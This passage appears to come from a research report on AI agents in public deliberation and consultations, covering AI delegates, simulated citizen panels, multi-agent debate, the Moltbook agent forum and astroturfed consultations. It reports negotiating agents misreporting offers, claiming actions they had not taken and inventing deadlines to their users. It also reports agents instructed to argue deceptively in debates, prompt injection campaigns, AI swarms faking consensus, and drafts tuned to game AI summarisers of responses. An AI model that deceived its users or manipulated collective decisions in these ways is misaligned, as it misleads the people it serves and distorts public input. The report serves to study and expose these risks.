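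Delegates could also make the tenants less equal. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a marketplace in which its Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees. Stronger models got better deals, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. Haggling over a price is not deliberation, but Anthis and colleagues found that the choice of model also affects influence over a shared budget. A public body could give everyone the same model, but it would then be choosing the default view that all the agents drift towards.

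There is some evidence that keeping users involved helps. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations, some with no user present and others with another model playing the user. Agents that could consult their user won 13.7% more on average. When the user talked with the agent at the start and then gave only neutral replies, the gain was 7.0%. The benefit came mostly from games in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Having a user made no significant difference in two games where the parties also had to find trades that suited both, which is closer to deliberation.

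Consulting the user also created new opportunities to mislead them. In 14.3% of games, agents with a user misreported an offer, claimed to have done something they had not, or invented a deadline. The simulated users couldn't see the negotiation, so they had only the agent's account of it. A deliberation platform should let people read what their agent wrote and what others replied, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

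People may also reject good suggestions from an agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, but users who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Those who let the AI act for them seemed to do better, mainly because they could not interfere. Interfering may just be a mistake when the goal is to make money, but a deliberation usually has no independent measure of the right answer, so a person who overrules the agent may be telling it what they actually want.

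Changing one's mind is the hardest part of deliberation to delegate. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, a faithful agent would have to concede whenever its user would have been persuaded, so it would have to predict how the user would respond to arguments they have never heard. Anthis and colleagues told their agents to consider adapting if the discussion disproved a user's reasons, but never to claim that the user had changed their mind. This is honest, but it leaves the user with their old opinion and a group decision based on reasons they may not know.

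In the experiment with 746 people, participants revised their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. The difference is statistically significant but small. It would probably be larger on a platform like Habermolt, because these participants followed their agent's discussion and answered questions about it as it went along, while someone whose agent joined a deliberation overnight may never read any of it. Some of the revision would have happened without any discussion, since people rarely divide a budget exactly the same way twice. How much is unknown, because the study had no group that simply answered twice.

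Low and Duys accept that people could lose the habit of arguing things through, and that predicting someone's preference does not give an agent a mandate to act on it. The agent could reduce both problems by returning to its user before the final ranking with the strongest argument it had met against the user's view, and asking whether the user still held that view. This would take a few minutes of the user's time for each decision, which would limit how many deliberations an agent could join.

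## Groups made up only of AI agents

Researchers have two purposes for running discussions in which every participant is an AI agent. One is to simulate a public, in which case the agents play citizens and the result should match what real citizens would say. The other is to answer a question better than one model could alone, by pooling several, in which case the result should be correct.

In either case, the agents can have a lively discussion that doesn't affect the outcome. Agents running on the same model share its tendencies, as the similar opinions on Habermolt suggest, so six agents may all give the same answer. One way to test whether the discussion matters is to remove it and see whether the result changes.

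### Simulated citizens and real surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested simulated participants on six models. They used 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys.

With GPT-6 Sol, the main model, the personas' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. Only 11% of personas preferred tax benefits to cash support for families, compared with 56% of the people surveyed. With the other five models, the difference was 23 to 31 points.

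An organiser would probably struggle to adjust for a gap like this, because the personas did not reliably reproduce the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6 Sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. They also varied too little within groups. On three questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

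Adding a full life story to the four demographic facts did not narrow the gap further. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with only the demographic facts, and 31 with the full life story.

### Debates and monologues

Jang and colleagues then put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, and a private survey recorded its position before the debate and after every round. The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Agents replied to each other and gave more reasons as the debate went on, and nearly half of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides.

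The researchers repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The rooms ended with almost the same split of opinion. On whether to put the environment ahead of economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six agents favoured the environment, whether they had debated or written monologues. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues across all questions was less than half an agent per room.

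The other agents' arguments had some effect. With GPT-6 Sol, the difference between a debate and a monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of that extra difference came from the one question on which the personas were divided. The exchange apparently had some influence where the model had no settled answer, but very little where it had one.

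A one-sentence instruction reminding each agent at the start which side it had chosen had a far larger effect. It cut the share of GPT-6 Sol agents that changed sides from 48% to zero, and the share in the other models from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15%. A designer can therefore use one line to influence how readily simulated participants change sides, and a reader would struggle to detect this from the transcript. AI judges rated discussions in which no agent changed sides at least as highly as the others on most measures of quality.

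### The Shin-Kori comparison

In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors. Its members gave their opinions before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session.

For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real people's answers to the first survey. Each agent had one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

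| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologues instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | n/a |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

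The real panel recommended resuming construction of the plant, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it, even though the models gave the real result correctly when asked directly. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real panel.

These percentages leave out undecided members, which makes the real panel appear to have hardly moved. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%, while support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of all members and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Much of the change in Shin-Kori came from people making up their minds. When the agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% of them did so at the start, depending on the model.

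Jang and colleagues also showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the stated source. GPT-6 Sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was presented as their own last contribution, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents were less likely to accept an argument from a participant than the same argument with no source. Simulated members who discount each other's arguments this heavily are a poor substitute for a panel that meets to hear each other, although people may discount each other's arguments too, and the test had no human comparison.

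The simulation was much simpler than the real event. Two summaries of about 340 Korean characters replaced the study materials, and the agents had no experts to question. The researchers also ran the models with their reasoning mode switched off. A more detailed simulation might do better, and its developers could test it on the same poll.

### Simulation as rehearsal

A simulation can still be useful if nobody treats its output as public opinion. In *CHORUS*, Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss extreme weather on Deliberate, a platform for public consultations. The agents' roles included casual users, campaigners, sceptics and an expert. A random process set when each agent posted, because letting the model choose would have made the timing unrealistic. The run simulated 20 minutes of discussion and cost less than two euros. An organiser could use such a run to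 test a platform's summaries before citizens take part.

*AGORA* (2026) simulates deliberation about public transport and varies the set-up to see how much the result changes, a method called sensitivity analysis. It explicitly does not aim for realistic behaviour.

Rehearsal can also bring up arguments an organiser has missed. In Jang and colleagues' debates, GPT-6 Sol agents each gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first contribution and 4.1 by the end. An organiser could check a briefing paper against a list of the agents' reasons. Jang and colleagues had no benchmark to show whether real people would raise the same arguments, so the list can add to the paper but can't show that the paper is complete.

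The stakes are higher when officials use a simulation to choose a policy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of simulating a crowd at a large event to improve the evacuation plan. An attacker could use the same simulation to cause as much harm as possible. Similarly, a model of how immigrants respond to policy could improve services or help a government plan deportations. They propose three preconditions:

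- **No false neutrality.** Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Developers must check them against the communities' own experience and state what they can't capture.
- **Participation.** The people simulated should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. They should also be able to contest how officials interpret the results.
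- **Accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected need a formal way to challenge its use.

The participation requirement removes much of the saving that makes simulation attractive, because an organiser who has brought a community together to design a simulation could ask its members directly what they think. The extra work is reasonable for a simulation that will influence housing policy but would be excessive for a 20-minute test of a website.

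Luo and colleagues also point out that nobody can check a forecast for a policy that was never tried. Past deliberations with known results, such as Shin-Kori, allow a partial test. A simulation that can't reproduce those results deserves little trust on a new question, although one that can might still be wrong.

### Pooling models to get better answers

Pooling is easier to evaluate when the questions have correct answers. The standard method is multi-agent debate:

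1. Several agents answer the same question separately and give their reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' responses and writes a new answer, which may be the same as before.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answers from the last round count, and software can take a vote if they differ.

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of debate among three agents on hard mathematics problems. They compared a panel of three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with panels in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy. In one mixed panel, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to argue confidently for a wrong answer.

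| Panel | Share of first-round changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Two copies of Llama and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Two copies of Llama and a hostile gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 22% |

The three copies rarely changed their answers, and when they did, their new answers were usually wrong. With an honest gpt-oss-120b in the group, agents changed their answers in 42% of cases instead of 12%, and most of the additional changes were corrections.

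Diversity may not be the reason for this improvement, because gpt-oss-120b is also much better at mathematics than Llama. The 71% appears to include its own answers, so the two Llama agents probably gained less than the table suggests. Anyone considering a mixed panel should first check how well its strongest member does alone and how well a simple vote on the first answers does. Mixing helped less in the other two settings, where the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer fell from 74% to 59% for panels based on GPT-4.1 and from 84% to 75% for very small models doing easier arithmetic.

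Nilayam and colleagues also calculate the probability of hostility above which adding a new member does more harm than good. For the Llama panel, this break-even probability is 98% when measured by harmful changes. When measured by accuracy, an honest member adds 29 points and a hostile one takes away 20, so the break-even probability is 29 / (29 + 20), or about 59%. The 98% figure understates the risk. Nearly all of the original panel's changes were already harmful, so counting harmful changes misses most of the damage a hostile member does.

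Using a different model for one of the honest agents can protect a panel that has a hostile member. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. With a hostile copy of Llama in the group, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 31% of these problems. Replacing an honest Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%.

### Conformity and hidden errors

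In these debates the agents revise their answers together. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, by contrast, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested one agent that reads the opinions of five others and then decides alone. Most models coped with one or two wrong advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were wrong. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also lowered accuracy. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may resist better, although a reasoning model in the study was similarly vulnerable.

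A single hostile member can do much more damage if it keeps talking. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents spend 16 rounds discussing factual questions, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. Hostile agents kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call that the others could not see.

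With no hostile agents, 0.6% of honest agents gave the false answer at the end. That share rose to 44.8% with one hostile agent and 60.5% with three. Having more honest members hardly helped. On a matched set of questions, 39.3% of honest agents in groups of ten adopted the false answer, compared with 45.6% of those left alone with the hostile agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing the facts was not enough either, as two models that both knew 85% of the answers beforehand abandoned 25% and 80% of those answers.

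Most of this was not visible in the discussions. With three hostile agents present, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. In the other cases they mostly changed the subject or hedged. When agents still gave the correct answer privately, they contradicted the false one in the discussion in only 61.9% of their turns. A private answer is what a model writes when asked separately, with the recent discussion still in its input, and it may not reflect a stable belief. If the agents voted after such a discussion, the false answer could still win even though few had openly supported it. An organiser can check for this by recording each agent's answer before the discussion and comparing it with the vote.

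These results seem to conflict with the Korean debates, where the other agents' arguments made little difference, but the tasks were different. Huang and colleagues' hostile agents repeated one false factual claim for 16 rounds, while the Korean agents argued over policy for three rounds, often on questions where the model already favoured one side. Agents can evidently ignore good reasons in some settings and accept a repeated falsehood in others, so organisers need to test for both.

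### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operates on their owners' computers. At set intervals, OpenClaw has each agent fetch a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. In March, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

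Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced six such themes to their first appearance and found that none started with an agent that was clearly running on its own. One of them, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the platform's instructions.

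Li also found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments (131,399 of 405,707), nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The short gap suggests a shared script, but the evidence that one person ran all four accounts is mixed, because their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts.

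To estimate how many agents people were directing, Li measured how regularly each one posted:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

The score measures how irregular the gaps between an agent's posts are. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced and the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous. A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after it ended, compared with 36.9% overall.

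The 54.8% may be too high, because an agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine in which the agent checks the site every 30 minutes but only sometimes posts. Li also acknowledges that an agent's personality settings or technical faults could make its timing irregular.

People also shape agents without prompting individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also reports that people got around the site's checks to run spam and prompt injection campaigns. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners in topics, values and style, even when the owner had written no public profile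 for the agent.

These opinions had little discussion to influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and formed no consensus. They did respond to rewards. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and then drifted from their stated personas. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity followed some of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, so a platform's traffic data can look normal even when its participants hardly engage with each other.

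### Reading agent activity as opinion

The number of agents that post about an issue is a poor measure of how many people care about it. According to Li, security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The platform's instructions also affect how much agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned its checklist in March, and that agents ignored a request to upvote good posts until the site added upvoting to the checklist. A sudden rise in support for a proposal could likewise result from a small change in the platform's instructions.

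An agent that resembles its owner may still provide some information about that person's views. But the resemblance is a statistical tendency across thousands of agent-owner pairs, and it doesn't show that a particular owner would agree with a particular post, which the owner may not even have read.

Anyone using such a platform to study public opinion would need to count people instead of comments or accounts. On Moltbook, counting comments would have given four accounts almost a third of the total, and counting accounts would have given an owner with 88 agents 88 times the weight of an owner with one. Counting each owner once would remove both distortions, but the result would still describe only people who run agents, and only the views they had confirmed as their own.

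## Astroturfing of public consultations

Officials who run a public consultation assume that each response comes from a person who wanted to send it, whereas everyone on Moltbook knows that the accounts are supposed to be agents. Respondents to a consultation rarely see each other's answers and often don't have to prove who they are, so an operator who wants to fake public opinion may only need to fill in a form many times.

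### What a fake public costs

An operator who wants to pass for thousands of people has to pay for identities, text, submission and amplification, and language models lower some of these costs much more than others.

| Cost | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Invented names, or lists of real people | A believable life story is almost free, but a working phone number or identity document costs what it always did |
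| Text | Copies of a template, or paid writers | Thousands of letters in different voices, for very little |
| Submission | A script that fills in the form | Little change for simple forms; agents can handle some forms that would stop a script |
| Amplification | Staff who run accounts that share and reply | One operator can run many accounts that hold conversations and remember them |

The fall in the cost of text matters most for consultations, because repeated wording used to be the easiest sign of an organised campaign.

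It also matters who is behind a response. The named sender of a machine-written letter may be invented, may be a real person whose name was used without permission, or may be someone who read the letter, agreed with it and sent it. Software that detects AI writing could flag all three letters, although only the last came from a willing participant.

### Two cases from before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had sent more than 7.7 million in favour of the rules, using invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies had sent about 8.5 million against the rules, using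 real people's names. The campaign had paid marketing firms to collect people's consent, but most of the firms fabricated it. The companies spent $4.2 million on these comments, or about 50 cents each.

Much of the text in that consultation was copied or assembled from stock phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that software could already write more convincing comments. He trained GPT-2, an early language model, on real comments about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. He then submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on Idaho's plan to add a work requirement, 55% of the 1,810 received. People did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

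### The British vaping consultation

From October to December 2023, the British government consulted on phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them, or 76%, and analysed only the other 27,921. It reached this conclusion because the data did not fit the route the online form takes a person through, many responses were duplicates, and they came in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

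These totals have been public since early 2024, and *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a paper on the industry's arguments, also mentions about 90,000 suspected bots. The contents of the discarded responses became known only in October 2026, when Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short report in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) says that almost all the flagged responses focused on opposing one proposal, to restrict sales of disposable vapes.

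The flagged responses would have reversed the result. Without them, 79.6% of those who answered supported restrictions and 18% were opposed. Counting them would have raised opposition to 81.3%, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news site's account of the study. About 5,000 genuine opponents and 90,800 automated ones would have outnumbered about 22,000 supporters by more than four to one.

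The evidence doesn't support the many headlines that blamed AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, told doctors that AI bots had created more than three-quarters of the responses, and the Guardian also described the bots as AI. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to what the department told the researchers, every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers. The bots left all 27 of the form's free-text boxes empty. All but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and those 90,833 also gave social media as the way they had heard about the consultation. A short script could have done all this long before language models existed. Somebody may have used a model to write the script, but nothing in the published evidence suggests it. The study refers to automated interference and does not identify the technology.

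Maani and Gilmore also had to rely on the department's classification. The department refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, then refused a narrower request, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It finally released the content of the flagged responses without the technical data about where they came from, so nobody outside government can check the flags. Maani and Gilmore do not say who sent the responses, but they think a coordinated campaign is likely.

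Much of the published description would also fit an innocent explanation, in which a campaign website let real people click a button and then submitted three standard answers for each of them. Those responses would also have been near-identical, come from few addresses and skipped most of the form. This seems unlikely, because a campaign with 90,000 supporters would normally leave public traces and its organisers would have complained when the government discarded the responses. The department also called its identification unambiguous, but only the technical data could rule this explanation out.

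The department caught a very crude operation. A more careful one could have targeted a question on which responses were more evenly split, using far fewer fake responses. For example, 48.5% said specialist vape shops should be exempt from display restrictions, and 46.1% said they should not. That gap is at most about 670 responses, or 12 a day over the eight weeks, which would not have been a suspicious volume. An operator could have used a language model to fill in the text boxes differently each time.

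How well an organiser can check for fraud afterwards depends on what it records. Ireland held its own vaping consultation that winter and received 15,821 responses. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) reports that the Irish department took people's word that they lived in Ireland and collected no identifying information, so it could not establish whether any response was fraudulent.

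### Disputed consent in California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered rules that would have gradually shifted the market from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers were to raise heat pumps to 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay a fee of up to $500 for some gas appliances they still sold. The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules and rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

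The Los Angeles Times later found from public records that the comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that markets an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology, which republished the investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. When agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026). Local officials in North Carolina have reported similar denials, also involving CiviClick, over gas projects there.

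Three denials justify an investigation but don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false. People who sent a comment may have forgotten it after several months, and people whose names were stolen may ignore an unexpected email from a regulator. Canary Media calls the agency's checks inconclusive. It is also unclear how much the comments influenced a board that was already closely divided.

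Consent matters more here than the use of AI. If a resident knowingly sends a comment that a model wrote, it is at least that resident's comment, but a letter that a human consultant writes and sends in a resident's name without asking is a forgery, however personal it sounds.

A similar dispute followed further north. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron funded a group that opposed a rule on gas water heaters, and that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. On 4 November 2026 the Bay Area Air District's board kept the rule, postponed it by a year to January 2028 and added exemptions, including one for low-income owners. The district's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) attributes the changes to questions the board raised about cost in May, and dates the draft amendments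 to July. This is the district's own account, but a campaign's claim of victory isn't evidence that its comments influenced the decision.

### Real people sending a company's words

The clearest recent case of language models writing consultation responses on a large scale comes from a 2026 European Commission consultation on stricter rules for tobacco, vapes and nicotine pouches. It received more than 80,000 comments, while 97% of such consultations draw fewer than 1,000. The tobacco company Philip Morris had put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice". DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) describes how a code on the poster led to a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text that the user could send to the Commission.

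The Dutch news organisations NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes Pointer's finding that 35% of all the responses, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, were AI-generated. DutchNews puts the overall figure at about 30%, but *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (National Committee Against Smoking, 2026) gives a count of 22,500 AI-written responses, which matches the 35%.

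The detector could not show which tool had produced a text or whether the sender believed it. The committee, a French campaign group, attributes nearly all the AI-written responses to the Philip Morris tool, but also accuses other companies of influencing the consultation. In June, before the journalists published their findings, Synhaeve, Oosterhuis and Krul (2026) stated in a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. They asked the government to press the Commission to examine such responses critically.

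Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it, so their contributions remained their own. This is a serious defence, because nobody has shown that these senders were invented, but the tool's design weakens it. According to the National Committee Against Smoking, only one of the 11 "important aspects" users could choose favoured stricter rules. The committee also reports that at least 50 letters contained objections the tool had added without the sender selecting them. Users could delete these objections, but many people probably skim a finished letter before sending it. The letter may also change their views, as the opinionated writing assistant did in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

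In August, the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled against the campaign. *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026), published by the anti-tobacco site TabakNee, reports that the watchdog found the campaign and the tool strongly steering and recommended that Philip Morris stop advertising in this way. The watchdog applied the country's ban on tobacco advertising and did not rule on whether the responses were valid. A company selling a less regulated product could probably run the same campaign without breaking that law. The Commission has said it will take AI campaigns into account when it weighs the responses.

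### Cyborg propaganda and AI swarms

In *How Cyborg Propaganda Reshapes Collective Action* (2026), Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe a more developed form of this method, which they call cyborg propaganda. An organiser's app sends instructions to thousands of supporters, and a language model writes a different post for each of them to publish from their own account. The software monitors the public's reaction and adjusts the next instructions. Checks for fake accounts don't detect this, because every account belongs to a real person who approved the post. Rules written for bot networks may not apply either.

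Kunst and colleagues see both benefits and risks in the practice. Scattered citizens with small followings could use it to be heard, much as workers gain influence by forming a union, but it could also turn them into mouthpieces for a strategy they had no part in choosing. Which description fits depends largely on who sets the message. Members of a tenants' association who voted on its demands before the app wrote their letters have organised themselves, whereas smokers who scanned a poster in a shop had no say in which arguments Philip Morris offered them.

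In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues describe AI swarms as groups of agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate towards a goal and adapt to how people respond. These swarms involve no willing supporters. Schroeder and colleagues see a false consensus as the main danger. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so a swarm that expresses the same opinion in different voices across many communities could shift real opinions as well as misrepresent them.

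The technical parts of this argument are plausible, given how long the undisclosed AI accounts lasted on Change My View. It is less certain that such accounts would change public opinion. The accounts on Change My View answered individual posts and did not act as a group, so the experiment did not measure whether many accounts that agree with each other change what people believe.

A swarm of agents would also gain little inside an ordinary consultation, because respondents seldom read each other's submissions. Sending 700 good letters from unrelated names would work as well as deploying 700 agents with memories and social connections. Swarms are more dangerous in the weeks before a consultation closes, on the social networks where people decide whether a proposal threatens them and which link to click. Every resulting response could come from a real person who wrote it unaided. Swarms would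 also be more useful on a tool such as Polis, where false votes directly change the result.

### The case for mass campaigns

Organised campaigns flooded consultations long before language models. When Britain consulted on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Maani and Gilmore cite this figure as an example of the tobacco industry's earlier efforts, but health and environmental groups run such campaigns too. The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders* cites a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance that received 473,461 responses, 99.9% of which reportedly came through copy-and-paste forms from large organisations such as Friends of the Earth. In the Bay Area, supporters of the water heater rule offered their own page, Bay Area Clean Air's *Standard Sign On*, and promised to deliver each signer's name and message to the board.

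These campaigns are generally lawful, and they help people who care about a decision but do not have the time or confidence to write about it. A language model can also turn their notes into a clear letter in the official's language. Anyone who objects to the Philip Morris tool because a machine wrote the words has to explain why a letter written by a charity's press officer is better.

High turnout can also be genuine. An EU consultation on tobacco taxes received 18,480 responses, mostly hostile. Critics of the tobacco industry alleged that it had flooded the consultation, partly because many responses contained phrases such as "harm reduction". The Critic replies that ordinary vapers use these phrases too, and that 4.6 million people answered a 2018 EU consultation on changing the clocks. It also cites researchers at Clearing the Air, a site that supports harm reduction, who found little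 repeated text and no sign of bots. A Commission official still suspected coordination. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* mentions submissions in the final hours that appeared to use the names of public health experts falsely.

The wording of the responses is weak evidence for either side. People who read the same vaping forums would be expected to share a vocabulary. A lack of repetition used to be evidence against a bot campaign, but language models avoid repetition without being prompted to. The industry's better evidence is that respondents had to create an account with an email address and two-factor verification, though this only makes false identities harder to create.

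Varied wording also distinguishes AI-written letters from template letters. An official who receives 12,000 copies of one letter knows that 12,000 people may support it and that one organisation wrote the arguments. If a model rewrites the letter 12,000 times, the responses appear to come from 12,000 people who each thought about the matter independently. That impression is false even if every sender is real and sincere. Naming the organiser and the tool on each response would correct it without preventing anyone from taking part.

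Defenders also argue that none of this should matter much, because consultations are meant to show officials facts and arguments they have missed, not to count votes. A good objection should carry the same weight however many people send it. The British government applied this principle to the tobacco industry. It summarised the views of the 307 respondents who had declared links to the industry, but disregarded those views when deciding its policy because of the respondents' commercial interests.

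Yet the same UK government document gives percentages for nearly every question and describes respondents as "strongly in favour" of banning disposable vapes. Ministers, journalists and lobbyists cite such figures as evidence of public support. Percentages from people who chose to respond do not reliably measure public opinion, even when no bots are involved. A government that wants to know how many people support a ban should survey a random sample and use the consultation to collect reasons. An operator would then gain much less by sending the same reason thousands of times.

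### When software reads the responses

Even officials who care only about the arguments in responses increasingly use software to find them. In the vaping consultation, a program grouped individuals' free-text answers by the words they contained. At least two officials then looked at each group of words with a sample of quotations and named its theme. Officials themselves read the responses from organisations. If a campaign had submitted its responses as individuals, the software would therefore have grouped them and officials would have checked only samples.

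Governments now use language models to read more of the responses to public consultations. The British government's tool, Consult, was first used on a live consultation for the Scottish Government, about cosmetic procedures. Healthcare Management's *Government-built AI tool reviews consultation responses for first time* reports that the tool identified themes in more than 2,000 responses to six questions, officials checked and refined the themes, and the tool then sorted each response into them. According to Government Technology's *“Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation*, the government hopes to save about 75,000 days of work a year across 500 consultations.

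Tools that summarize responses by theme make floods of letters easier to handle, because officials no longer need years to read 100,000 of them. They also change which floods succeed. For example, if 2,000 people respond to a consultation, 200 of them (10%) might mention the cost to small shops. If an operator then adds 500 differently worded letters about that cost, the theme appears in 700 of 2,500 responses (28%) and may move to the top of the summary. A person who read those letters together might notice that they share a structure or that their anecdotes are oddly similar, but a tool that reduces each letter to a theme discards those details before an official sees them.

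An operator with access to a model similar to the one used to analyze submissions can also test drafts on it, see which ones it classifies as a separate theme or selects as a telling quotation, and submit more like them. This does not require the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. An AI writer can learn what raters on Community Notes like in a similar way, but in a consultation no volunteers from the other side vote on the result.

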